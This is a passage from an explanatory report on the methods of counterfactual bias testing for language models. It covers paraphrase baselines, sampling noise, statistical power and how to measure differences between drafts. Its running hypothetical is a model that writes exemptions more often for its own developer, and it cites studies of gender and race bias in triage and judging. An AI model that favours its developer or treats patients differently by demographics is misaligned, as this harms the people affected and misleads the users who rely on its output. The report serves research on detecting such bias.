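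### Every edit is a compound treatment

An edit can pass all of these checks and still change several things at once. Yang and colleagues argue that every counterfactual edit is a *compound treatment*, because a factor can only enter the prompt through particular words, and those words have other properties. Replacing "male" with "female" changes the patient's sex, but also how common the phrase is and which words tend to appear near it. The tester knows exactly which tokens changed, but not which of these differences the model responded to.

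This would be harmless if every wording led to the same outcome, a condition that statisticians call *treatment variation irrelevance*. If the tester could write the altered prompt in K different ways, x′₁ to x′ₖ, the condition is

E[m(Y) | x′₁] = E[m(Y) | x′₂] = … = E[m(Y) | x′ₖ]

There is evidence that wording can strongly affect a test's result. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022) reworded the sentences in existing tests for gender bias while preserving their content. For programs that judge whether a text is positive or negative, 33% of the reworded sentences led to a different conclusion about bias.

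Yang and colleagues take three possible remedies from the causal inference literature. One is to narrow the question until only one edit fits it. For example, "What happens if the first sentence of this memo names this rival?" has a definite answer, but the answer is not very useful.

Another check is to vary the wording and see whether the effect changes. If the memo introduces the rival in five different ways and the effect is between −14 and −16 points each time, the wording probably isn't responsible.

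The third is to accept that the effects differ and report their average. Suppose the five wordings give effects of −22, −18, −15, −12 and −8 points. Their simple average is −15. But if 60% of the ministry's memos use the wording with the smallest effect and each of the others accounts for 10%, the weighted average is −11.5. The tester has to say which mixture of wordings the average represents, and preferably choose one that resembles real requests.

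Yang and colleagues use a version of the third remedy, testing whether the target edit changes the output more than a paraphrase baseline does. They acknowledge that this measures an average over the particular wordings tested, not the effect of the factor itself.

### Separating ownership from size, country and fame

None of these remedies fully solves the problem with the rival's name. Even if the tester introduced the rival in fifty different ways, the rival would still be the same company with the same headquarters. The tester has to vary the company to separate the explanations.

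Suppose the first rival is smaller than the developer, foreign and less well known. The tester adds three more rivals, each of which resembles the developer in only one of these respects. The tester also invents a firm and describes it in the memo as smaller, foreign and little known. One version of the memo states that this firm built the model that is drafting the clause, and another states that it has no connection with the model. The table gives the exemption rates we would expect if a single feature explained the whole difference between 45% and 30%:

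| Firm named in the memo | If ownership matters | If size matters | If country matters | If fame matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| First rival: smaller, foreign, less known | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Rival as large as the developer | 30% | 45% | 30% | 30% |
| Rival from the developer's country | 30% | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| Rival as famous as the developer | 30% | 30% | 30% | 45% |
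| Invented firm, said to have built the model | 45% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Invented firm, said to have no connection | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Real results would be harder to interpret, because several features could matter at once. Each real rival also has its own history of lawsuits, safety policies and bad press, so each row needs more than one company. The invented firm's main advantage is that it has no history, but its name may still suggest a nationality, and the model may recognise that it doesn't exist.

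The statement about ownership draws attention to a possible conflict of interest that the original memo doesn't mention, which might make a model more careful. Mentioning the drafting model in both versions about the invented firm partly controls for this, but only one version describes a conflict. A model that learned in training who its developer is may also not believe the statement. A rate of 30% in both versions would therefore be weaker evidence against favouritism than a rate of 45% in just one of them would be for it.

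The effects of a compound treatment's parts can also cancel out. Small firms often get exemptions for good reasons. Suppose the model writes exemptions 15 percentage points more often for a rival because it is smaller, but 15 points less often because it isn't the model's developer. The test would find no difference, even though the model favours its developer. So finding no difference after changing a single name doesn't show that ownership has no influence.

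### When one label is stranger than the other

Many bias tests use templates, which are sentences with a blank for the name of a group. Every group then gets the same sentence, which seems to hold everything else fixed.

In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues filled such blanks with adjectives for six racial and ethnic groups. Some templates praised or criticised a group's culture. Others were neutral definitions of occupations, so that the definition of a cartoonist became that of a White or an Asian cartoonist. The team trained models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral families to label sentences as positive, neutral or negative, then counted how often each model wrongly labelled a positive or neutral sentence as negative.

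In the templates about culture, most of the models made this mistake significantly more often for sentences about White people than for the average group. They also mislabelled fewer of these sentences as positive. Taken at face value, these results mean the models are biased against White people.

The researchers suspect a flaw in the test. English texts usually mention race when a person isn't white and leave it out when they are, which linguists call markedness. "Black president" and "president" are both ordinary phrases, but "White president" is rare. The test's template uses the labels interchangeably, so the models may be reacting to how unusual the "White" label is. Kohankhaki and colleagues note that GPT-3's developers had found a similar result and suggested that text with no stated race better indicates how the model treats white people.

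This explanation is plausible but unproven. A similar pattern appeared when the researchers asked four of the models for a label without the extra training, so that training didn't cause it. But they didn't test markedness directly, and it can't easily explain all their results. In many of the tests, the models also gave too many negative labels to sentences about African Americans, which may reflect real bias, since "African American" is a common phrase.

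The models are also small and old, and the problem was already shrinking. The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of wrongly negative labels averaged about 21 percentage points in Llama 2 13B and 2 points in Llama 3 8B. The size of the gap in current models is unknown.

Kohankhaki and colleagues would prefer to identify the group a text concerns from records or people's own statements rather than insert labels. Such texts would be natural, but they would also differ in many other ways, like the memos in the ministry's archive. For drafting tasks, a tester can compromise by starting from a real document and changing only the signs of group membership that it would contain anyway, such as names and pronouns. A police report may well state a suspect's race, but it would be odd for a prompt about a reference letter to call the candidate "a White engineer".

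### The objection that race can't be changed alone

Some scholars argue that for race the problem goes deeper than wording. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), Kohler-Hausmann argues that it is a mistake to define discrimination as the effect of changing someone's race while everything else stays the same. She developed the argument further with the philosopher Lily Hu in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (2024). In outline, it goes as follows:

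1. A test isolates the effect of a factor only if the factor can change while everything else that matters stays the same.
2. Race is not a physical trait such as skin colour. It is a social category that slavery, colonisation and segregation created, and inequality is part of what defines it.
3. To perceive someone's race is therefore to form expectations about them, for example about their income, their neighbourhood and their risk of arrest.
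4. These expectations change the meaning of other facts. Two files that match on paper can then differ in the eyes of the person who reads them.
5. So no edit changes race alone. The tester has to decide which facts should match, and that decision depends on a view about what fair treatment requires.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann illustrate the fourth step with a society that believes in witches. A researcher shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a stick, either with a pointed hat and warts or without them. Her movements are the same either way, but viewers see a witch casting a spell when she has the hat and warts, and a woman talking to herself with a branch in her hand when she doesn't.

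Their more realistic example concerns two arrests in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. If a tester gives a Black suspect and a white suspect this same arrest location, a prosecutor may expect to find the Black suspect there and be surprised by the white one. Using the same location can therefore create a new difference between the cases.

The first two steps are partly philosophical, but researchers can check the claims in the next two. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite experiments in which names common among Black Americans led people to assume a lower social status or a criminal record, and one in which people were more likely to consider a push violent if the person pushing was Black. Language models probably behave similarly, since they learn from texts in which names, places and occupations occur together. The strange results for the word "White" in templates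 also fit the argument, because the labels matched in form but still weren't equivalent.

The last step affects what a result means. Suppose prosecutors charge white suspects more often than Black suspects with identical files. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that this doesn't yet establish discrimination against white suspects. The prosecutors may have given less weight to a Black suspect's earlier arrests because they think the police arrest Black people too readily. Whether they should do that is a moral question that more data can't answer.

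Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to state and defend the assumptions behind their experiments, not to stop experimenting. Researchers who test language models often fail to state and defend theirs. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (2023), a review of 77 papers that propose bias tests, reports that many depend on implicit assumptions about language, culture and what a model ought to do.

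### The reply that a test changes a cue

One common reply is that a test doesn't need to change anybody's race. Gaebler and colleagues define the effect as a response to *perceived* race. In their example, someone changes the stated race in a police report after the arrest and before a prosecutor reads it. The suspect's life up to that point stays the same, including any discrimination that contributed to the arrest, so the effect includes only the change in the prosecutor's decision.

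Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, thinks this is close but puts too much emphasis on perception. An experiment with invented job applications can provide evidence of discrimination even if nobody knows how many people read each application or when they noticed the name. The researchers change a signal, the name, which matters because it carries information about race. It can do so even if race is entirely a social construction. He accepts that whether something counts as a signal for race depends partly on sociological and moral questions.

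The reply works well for language models, because the edit is a known change to a text and the tester can measure its effect without deciding whether a model perceives anything. But it answers only part of the objection, by explaining how an experiment can have a well-defined treatment. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are mainly concerned with what anyone can conclude from the result. A name that signals race may also signal poverty, and if expectations about poverty are part of what race means in a society, adding more names, however many, won't completely separate the two.

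A counterfactual test can support a claim about which cues affect a model's drafts. Suppose a model drafts reference letters from identical CVs, and the letters mention leadership less often under one set of names than under another. This supports the claim that changing the names changed the letters. If the result holds for many names and for other signs of race, and if names that differ in class but not in race have little effect, it is reasonable to say that the model responds to signals of race. To call the difference discrimination, the tester also has to explain why the two candidates deserved the same letter. That is easy in this case, because the CVs were the same and a name is no evidence of leadership. A similar argument is harder to make about care plans that mention the risk of osteoporosis more often for women, since women do have a higher risk.

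## Separating the effect from noise and from rewording

In the ministry example, the exemption rate fell from 45% to 30% when the memo named the rival instead of the model's developer. This report has so far treated those rates as exact, but a tester can only estimate them from a limited number of drafts, so the drop could be noise. Even if the drop is real, the model might have reacted just as strongly to almost any change of wording, including one that had nothing to do with the firm.

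Each of these problems needs its own measure. Sampling noise is how much drafts vary by chance when the prompt stays the same. The *paraphrase baseline* is the variation that comes from rewording the prompt without changing its meaning.

### When two sets of drafts differ by chance

Suppose the tester ran each prompt 200 times and found an exemption in 90 drafts about the developer and 60 about the rival. The standard error measures how much the difference between the two rates would typically vary if the tester repeated the whole test:

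SE = √(0.45 × 0.55/200 + 0.30 × 0.70/200) = 0.048

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, so here it runs from about 6 to 24 points. The tester can be fairly sure that the new name lowered the exemption rate for this memo, but can't tell whether the rate fell slightly or by more than half. If the two prompts really had the same rate, a gap this large would appear in only about one test in 500. That probability, 0.002, is the *p-value*. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

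### Why temperature zero doesn't remove the noise

Rounding can make drafts vary even at temperature zero, because it can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. If a computer keeps only three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds back to 100, so adding 0.4 twice still leaves 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Servers usually process several users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the machine adds numbers. Users can't control the batch size because it depends on who else is sending requests. As *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains, a calculation can be exactly repeatable within one batch and still come out differently in another.

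*GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical once the lab used software whose results don't depend on the batch. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that long drafts are more likely to vary than short answers, because each token is another chance for a change. If each token had a one-in-10,000 chance of changing, a five-token answer would change in 0.05% of runs and a 3,000-token draft in 26%.

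Temperature zero also changes what the tester measures. Suppose the model adds the exemption by writing "unless" instead of a full stop, with a probability of 45% under one name and 30% under the other. At temperature zero, it would choose the full stop under both names, and the 15-point effect would disappear. If the probabilities were 51% and 49%, it would write "unless" under the first name only, and a two-point effect would become a 100-point effect. To measure the effect on real drafts, a tester should use the same temperature as the ministry's drafting tool.

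### A measured noise floor

Young and Matthews (2026) measured the remaining noise in *EQUITRIAGE*, which tested five models that rated the urgency of emergency patients on a five-level scale. They built short records from real hospital data, added invented first names, and paired 9,346 of the records with a version that had the gender switched and the name changed to match. They ran every model at temperature zero.

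To measure the noise, the researchers submitted 500 unchanged records to Gemini 3 Flash twice. The ratings differed in two of the 499 usable pairs (0.4%, 95% interval 0.05% to 1.4%). Swapping name and gender changed 11.7% of the same model's ratings, so noise seems to explain little of that. But the repeated runs used a different hosting service from the main experiment, and the researchers didn't run this check on the other four models.

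Another part of the study suggests that some of those models are much noisier. In one condition, Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from both records in each pair. The records had differed only in name and gender, so if the removal was complete, the model received the same text twice. These are the shares of pairs with different ratings:

| Model | Name and gender swapped | Name, age and gender removed |
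|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews present the last column as a measure of how well hiding a patient's identity works. It looks more like a second noise floor, and for three of the models it is at least as high as the supposed effect of gender. The comparison is imperfect because a record without an age may be harder to rate, which could make the ratings less stable. Still, one model's noise measurement can't be used for the others.

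DeepSeek's results show why the direction of the changes matters. When its two ratings differed after the swap, it rated the female version less urgent 2.15 times as often as the male version. With the identifying details removed, the ratio was 1.00. Noise should affect both sexes equally, so the imbalance is good evidence that gender affected the ratings, even though they changed no more often overall than they would from noise alone. For patients with chest pain, the female version was rated less urgent in 91 pairs and the male version in 10.

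### When a consistent model reacts to anything

Rewording would still be a problem without sampling noise. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, ran ten open models on 352 children's emergency records, with each model always choosing the most likely token. Seven models gave identical ratings in all five repeated runs. One gave the same rating every time for only 3.7% of the records, and the researchers excluded it.

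Qwen2.5-7B was among the perfectly consistent models. Adding a line to the record saying that the patient needed an interpreter changed 25.9% of its ratings. Adding "English" as the patient's language, which gives almost no information in an American hospital, changed 19.0%, so the 25.9% is not strong evidence of bias by itself. The content of the line probably still had some influence, because the interpreter line mostly made ratings more urgent and the English line mostly made them less urgent.

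In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) measured variation from noise and from rewording on the same scale. At temperature zero, the number of distinct answers from GPT-4o mini was 24% of the number of runs when the prompt stayed the same, and 57% when its wording changed slightly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 9% and 27%. This is a small study by a single author, and it counts answers as distinct if their wording differs at all, however trivially. The measure is useless at a temperature of 0.7, because nearly every run produces a distinct text.

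The clearest demonstration comes from the 919 medical exam questions in which Yang and colleagues swapped the gendered words. The patient's sex was irrelevant to the diagnosis in every question, but an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after the swap. When another model instead paraphrased one sentence in each original question, 14.1% of the answers changed. The difference between the two rates could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

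A 70-billion-parameter version changed its answers less often, and there the swap did have an effect beyond that of rewording. The swap changed 7.4% of answers, compared with 6.0% for paraphrases (p = 0.038). The difference is 1.4 percentage points, but a tester without the paraphrase baseline would have reported the full 7.4%.

### Matching the size of the edit

A paraphrase baseline is fair only if the paraphrase changes about as much text as the edit. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens that a paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, the share of changed answers to one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. A paraphrase that changes much more text than the edit could therefore hide a real effect, and one that changes much less could make an effect appear where there is none.

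Their procedure for matching the two goes like this:

1. Count the tokens that the target edit inserts, deletes or replaces, as a share of the original prompt.
2. Ask a language model to paraphrase the original prompt while changing the same share.
3. Measure the result, report it to the model, and have it try again until the share is within half a percentage point of the target.
4. After 50 failed attempts, use the closest paraphrase that doesn't change more than the target edit does.

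In one example, a patient asks about arm pain after sneezing. Changing the patient's sex replaces one of the 58 tokens in the message, so the matching paraphrase also replaces one, turning "somewhat intense" into "fairly intense". Matching worked for 98% of the gender edits but often failed for edits that rewrote the message in a different style, because it is hard for a model to change that many tokens without changing the meaning.

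### What was left of an earlier finding

Yang and colleagues used the matched baseline to re-examine MedPerturb, a set of patient descriptions whose creators had reported that gender and writing style influenced models more than human experts. For each of 100 descriptions, two Llama 3.1 models answered three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient could manage at home. Of the four edits tested, two swapped or removed the signs of gender, one made the patient sound uncertain, and one added colourful language such as exclamations.

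With five ways of measuring the change in the answers, this made 120 tests. Only five were significant, all for colourful language with the smaller model. None of the gender edits differed reliably from a paraphrase.

The apparent effect of the colourful edits depended heavily on the baseline. For the smaller model, they changed 26 percentage points more of the answers about managing at home than a fixed, unrelated sentence did, but 17 points more than a matched paraphrase did. For the larger model, the excess fell from 10 points to 2 with the matched paraphrase.

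They also tested the edits against sampling noise alone. They sampled ten answers to each original prompt and ten to each altered one, pooled all 20 and repeatedly dealt them at random into two groups of ten. If the original and altered answers differ more than the random groups do, chance is a poor explanation. With B random deals, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of deals with a difference at least as large as the real one) / (1 + B)

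The edit's effect exceeded sampling noise in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, including two in which the edit swapped the patient's gender. In 12 of those 14, it did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. Part of this drop occurs because the second test uses a different statistic and is more demanding. But a tester who had stopped after the first test would have reported 14 effects, most of which may reflect only a general sensitivity to wording.

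A test this strict might fail to detect any effect, so the researchers checked it against one that had to exist. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The two models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, far above the baseline. As a negative check, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. None of the five measures was significant for the larger model, and only one was for the smaller model, barely (p = 0.046).

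The positive check is worth running because a model that ignored every addition to a prompt would look perfectly fair. Aljohani and colleagues ruled this out for their most stable model by adding that the child was having a seizure, which made every rating more urgent. However, the check shows only that the test can detect a very large effect.

### Testing for size and for direction

There are two ways to compare an edit with its paraphrase. The first considers only how much the output changes. For each original prompt xᵢ, the tester has an altered prompt xᵢ′ and a paraphrase xᵢ″, and calculates

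Dᵢ = d(xᵢ, xᵢ′) − d(xᵢ, xᵢ″)

where d is the distance between the model's answers to two prompts. Yang and colleagues mainly used distances between the probabilities that the model gave to each possible answer. Drafts need other measures, but the test works the same way. With N prompts, the test statistic is

t = mean of D / (standard deviation of D / √N)

A large positive t means that the target edit typically changes the output more than the paraphrase does. This is a *paired test* because it compares each prompt with its own paraphrase. Any edit to a prompt about a borderline case may change the output a lot, and the subtraction removes much of this sensitivity.

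The second way also considers the direction of the change. It suits factors that the tester can change both ways, such as male to female and female to male. Yang and colleagues used it on 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. They asked Qwen3 models for each person's profession and recorded the log-odds of "professor", meaning the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "nurse". They then fitted the regression

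Δᵢ = β × gᵢ + εᵢ

where Δᵢ is the log-odds for the gender-swapped biography minus the log-odds for its paraphrase, gᵢ is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and εᵢ is the remaining variation.

With equal numbers of swaps in each direction, β is half the difference between the two average changes. Suppose swaps to female lower the log-odds by 0.7 on average and swaps to male raise them by 0.3. Then β is (−0.7 − 0.3)/2 = −0.5. The effect common to swaps in both directions, −0.2, cancels out in the subtraction.

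The real estimates were close to −0.5 for both models, with p-values far too small for chance to be a plausible explanation. A change of that size would lower an even chance of "professor" to 38%. But few of the biographies were close calls, so the share of answers that changed was less than one percentage point higher with the swap than with the paraphrase. Gender therefore hardly affected the final answers to this easy question. The same shift could change many answers in a task with more borderline cases, and a tester who only counted changed answers here would have missed it.

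### DiscrimEval and the missing direction

Yang and colleagues also re-examined DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions about people that Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023 to measure discrimination. They compared a white 60-year-old man with 14 other profiles across 70 scenarios. With Llama 3.1 70B, describing the person as Black raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%. But none of the 14 profiles changed the answers significantly more than a matched paraphrase did.

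This null result is weaker than it looks, because the tests ignored the direction of the changes. A set of paraphrases can raise the log-odds in half the scenarios and lower them in the other half. These changes could be as large as those for the Black profile and still average zero, so they would not explain a consistent shift in favour of one group. Yang and colleagues say their regression fits this design less well, because every profile has the same reference. But a simpler check would be to compare the average signed shift for each profile with that for its paraphrases.

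We can't assume that the effects of paraphrasing average out, though. When Yang and colleagues repeated an older study of race and pain treatment with GPT-2 Large, five of 28 comparisons between groups were significant. In four of those five, paraphrasing the description also significantly shifted the probability of refusing treatment. GPT-2 is a weak, old model, but the result shows that rewording can push answers in a consistent direction.

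### What a null result leaves open

A paraphrase used as a baseline may change the meaning slightly, especially in medicine, where a patient with "fairly intense" pain may seem a little worse off than one with "somewhat intense" pain. The baseline then includes the model's response to a change in meaning, so the target edit needs too large an effect to stand out from it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and advise readers to treat a null result as a failure to distinguish the edit from a paraphrase, not as proof that the factor has no effect.

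Their samples are also small. In the exam experiment with the smaller model, the gender swap changed 0.8 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. The 95% interval, calculated back from the p-value, is roughly −2 to +3 points, so the swap may have changed up to about 30 more of the 919 answers than paraphrasing did. MedPerturb has only 100 descriptions, and a test of that size can easily miss a difference of five or ten points.

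A more basic objection is that if changing a patient's sex changes the diagnosis in 15% of cases, that is a problem for patients whether or not a paraphrase would do the same. The paraphrase baseline helps to explain why the answers change. Someone claiming that the model is biased against women needs that explanation, but someone claiming that it is too unreliable for diagnosis doesn't. A high baseline is further evidence that the model is unreliable.

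### Two verdicts on the ministry's memo

Suppose the tester now writes ten paraphrases of the original memo. Each still names the developer and changes about as many words as swapping the firm did. The tester runs each paraphrase 200 times, and the exemption rate differs from 45% by 1 to 12 points, in either direction, compared with 15 points when the memo named the rival.

If naming the rival were just another rewording, each of the 11 edits would be equally likely to produce the largest shift. The chance that it would be this one is 1 in 11, and the formula for the random deals gives the same result:

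p = (1 + 0) / (1 + 10) = 1/11 ≈ 0.09

This isn't significant, although the comparison with sampling noise gave a p-value of 0.002. The two results are compatible because they test different claims. The comparison with sampling noise supports the claim that these two exact memos lead to different exemption rates. The comparison with rewording tests whether the firm's name matters more than an arbitrary change of wording, and the tester has only ten arbitrary changes to compare it with.

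With ten paraphrases, the p-value could not have been below 0.09, even if naming the rival had eliminated exemptions altogether. The tester would need at least 19 paraphrases to reach 0.05. For now, the tester can conclude that the name probably affected this memo's exemption rate, but the evidence that its effect differs from that of other edits is only suggestive.

Part of the 12-point shift is probably sampling noise too. If the tester ran ten paraphrases 200 times each and none had any real effect, the largest shift would still typically be about 8 points. More runs would reduce this noise, and so would coupled sampling, which gives both prompts the same random numbers. Neither would reduce the model's real sensitivity to wording.

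### Why more memos help more than more runs

The ministry will write many memos, and the effect of the firm's name probably differs between them. A tester with M memos who runs both versions of each n times gets an average effect with the standard error

SE = √(τ²/M + σ²/(M × n))

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effect between memos, and σ² is the variance from run to run, added up over the two prompts. More runs reduce only the second term, while more memos reduce both. If τ is 10 points and the exemption rates are around 45% and 30%, the standard errors are:

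| Memos | Runs of each prompt | Total drafts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 400 | 11.1 points |
| 1 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 10.1 points |
| 10 | 20 | 400 | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 200 | 4,000 | 3.5 points |
| 100 | 20 | 4,000 | 1.8 points |

Spreading the original 400 drafts over ten memos nearly halves the standard error, and the only extra work is finding or writing the memos. Running a single memo ten times as many times barely reduces the error.

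More memos also make the paraphrase baseline more useful. Suppose the tester writes one paraphrase and one altered version of each of 40 memos, then runs the original and both new versions 20 times each, for a total of 2,400 drafts. If naming the rival lowers the exemption rate by 15 points on average, and the effects of paraphrasing vary around zero with a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between the two effects has a 95% interval of about 9 to 21 points. The test with ten paraphrases of a single memo used the same number of drafts and gave a p-value of 0.09.

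### Planning the sample and correcting for many tests

*Power* is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size. Testers often aim for 80%. To detect a difference between two exemption rates p and p′ with that power, the number of runs of each prompt should be about

n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + p′(1 − p′)] / (p − p′)²

For rates of 45% and 30%, this gives 160 runs of each prompt. For 45% and 40%, it gives about 1,530, because an effect a third as large needs nearly ten times as many. With only 200 runs of each prompt, the tester would have a 17% chance of detecting that 5-point difference, so a null result would be poor evidence that the firm's name is harmless.

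The formula applies to a single memo. For an average over many memos, the tester also needs an estimate of τ, which they can get from a small pilot. If τ is again 10 points, detecting a 5-point average effect with 20 runs of each prompt takes about 108 memos.

Simulation can replace the formula when the outcome measure is more complicated. Yang and colleagues took real answers from their models, added artificial effects of known size, and counted how often each measure detected them. Measuring distances between probabilities easily detected moderate effects that counting changed answers mostly missed. The difference was greatest when nearly all the answers were the same. Likewise, if 99% of the ministry's drafts contain an exemption, a yes-or-no measure can barely register a further increase, so the tester should count or grade the exemptions.

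The last danger is running many tests and reporting only the significant results. If a tester runs independent tests on 20 factors that have no effect, the chance that at least one gives a p-value below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Yang and colleagues applied it to groups of 12 tests in the MedPerturb analysis, so a result needed a p-value below about 0.004 to count as significant.

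The correction makes real effects harder to detect, especially in the test that ranks an edit among paraphrases. With 12 factors, that test needs at least 239 paraphrases for even the largest possible effect to pass. It takes less work to choose one main outcome measure and a few factors before seeing any drafts, and to run a new test with new memos if anything else turns up.

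## Measuring the difference between two sets of drafts

The most sensitive measures in Yang and colleagues' experiments, the Jensen-Shannon and Kullback-Leibler divergences, compare the probabilities of the possible answers. Yang and colleagues note that these measures don't work for open-ended text, where no single token contains the answer, or for closed models such as Claude, which don't supply the probabilities. In a drafting test, the tester usually has only two sets of finished drafts to compare.

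### Coding features

The most direct approach is to ask the same questions about every draft. For the ministry's reporting clause, a tester might ask how many hours a firm has to report an incident, whether anyone is exempt, and what the maximum penalty is. A lawyer, a search program or a language model records the answers for each draft, and the tester compares the answers for one prompt's drafts with those for the other's.

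*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures the difference between two sets of documents with a language model that answers yes or no for each document, defaulting to no when unsure. A program then counts the answers and accepts a difference of more than one percentage point. That threshold suits only very large collections, because with 200 drafts from each prompt, chance alone would often produce a bigger gap.

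Errors in coding the drafts usually make an effect look smaller. Suppose a program finds 90% of the real exemptions but also wrongly reports an exemption in 5% of the drafts that have none. True exemption rates of 45% and 30% would then appear as 43.3% and 30.5%, so the measured effect would be about 13 points instead of 15.

The program's errors are more dangerous when they depend on the prompt. Suppose the true rate is 45% under both prompts, but the drafts about the rival tend to use unusual wording for exemptions, and the program finds only 60% of the exemptions in those drafts. The measured rates would be 43% and 30%, which is very close to the effect in the running example. A person should therefore check a sample of drafts from each prompt separately.

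### Word lists and sentiment scores

A program can also count words from a prepared list. Amiri-Margavi, Davodi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, used this method on career advice from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote 30 requests and introduced the user in eight ways, varying age, gender and nationality. One of their measures was hedging, meaning words such as "might" and "could":

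hedging rate = 100 × hedging words / all words

They also counted polite and negative expressions and scored sentiment with VADER, a tool that rates a text mainly by the emotional value of its words. Neither model refused any request, but GPT-4 hedged significantly more when the user was a younger man.

These measures take little compute, and anyone can repeat them exactly. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues generated only one answer per request and identity, so a difference on any single request could be noise, though comparing across all 30 requests averages out some of the noise.

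Word-based measures typically fail when a word means something else in the field. "May" often expresses doubt in advice, but it grants permission in a statute. Words such as "harm", "failure" and "penalty" make a clause score as negative, even though they are ordinary in a law about incidents. A sentiment score could fall because the clause became stricter, or because it described the incidents in more detail.

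### Distances between embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual way to compare the lists a and b is cosine similarity:

s(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

Identical lists have a similarity of 1. Subtracting the similarity from 1 gives a distance.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses embeddings to compare revisions of 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The students had revised their own essays after expert feedback in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Three language models revised the same first drafts with the same feedback. The models' revisions moved further from the originals than the students' did, and mostly in one direction, even when the models were told to make minimal edits.

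The distance doesn't show what changed or whether it matters. One student concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. This reversed the argument while keeping most of the vocabulary.

The same problem is easy to show with clauses. A very simple embedding just counts how often each word occurs, which makes the distances easy to check by hand. This table compares three invented clauses:

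| Clause | Exemption? | Distance from the first clause |
|---|---|---|
| The provider shall report the incident within 72 hours. | No | 0 |
| The provider shall report the incident within 72 hours unless it has been resolved. | Yes | 0.17 |
| Any company must notify the regulator of a serious event no later than three days afterwards. | No | 0.85 |

The second clause is close to the first by word counts, and the third is far away. The coded feature is the same in the first and third clauses but differs in the second. A lawyer would group the clauses as the coded feature does, because the second lets a firm avoid reporting by fixing the problem quickly. A modern embedding model would place the third clause much closer to the first than word counts do, since it is roughly a paraphrase. But the model's training does not guarantee that five words with a large legal effect will affect the measured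 distance more than a change of style.

### A model as judge

A language model can also compare two drafts directly, for example to identify which is stricter. Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, had 13 models write persuasive messages to a male or a female recipient. GPT-4o then compared the messages in each pair on 19 qualities, such as affection and directness, using a scale from −3 to 3.

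Judge models can favour a text because of its position, so Pauli and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders. If a positive number means that the text shown first has more of the quality, the combined score is

ε = (εₐ − ε_b) / 2

where εₐ is the score in the original order and ε_b the score after the swap. Scores of +2 and −1 favour the same text both times and combine to 1.5. Scores of +1 and +1 only favour the first position, and they cancel out. Across the models, messages to women came out as more affectionate and those to men as more direct.

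*It's How You Ask* (2026) uses less compute per pair by showing each pair to the judge only once, in a random order and at a temperature of 1. The random order keeps position from favouring either group on average, but position bias and sampling noise still affect each verdict, so the tester needs more pairs.

Judges can also react to information unrelated to the text's quality. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10. He changed only the filename, for example to suggest that the document came from Chen, Sergey or Claude. Each model rated every combination of document and filename 152 times. A filename typically changed the rating by 0.1 to 0.2 points, but the largest gap for a single document was 0.85.

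The direction of the bias depended on the document. Gemini rated one text 0.24 points higher when it came from Chen instead of Sergey, and another 0.35 points lower. The average difference across the four documents was only 0.05, so a tester who checked only the average would have thought Gemini nearly neutral. Popov used few documents, all his own. He put the filename in the prompt because the service he used removed the names of uploaded files. In a small extra trial with one document and one model, uploading the file changed both the ratings and the bias.

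### Blinded readers

Experts can notice problems that nobody put on a list, but they have biases too. Popov cites an experiment in which referees found the same paper more novel and more clearly written when it carried a Nobel laureate's name. Readers should therefore not know which prompt a draft came from. For the ministry's clauses, a blinded reading could go like this:

1. Replace the firm's name with a neutral label in every draft, and remove other clues such as its products or headquarters.
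2. Shuffle the drafts from both prompts together and give each a random number.
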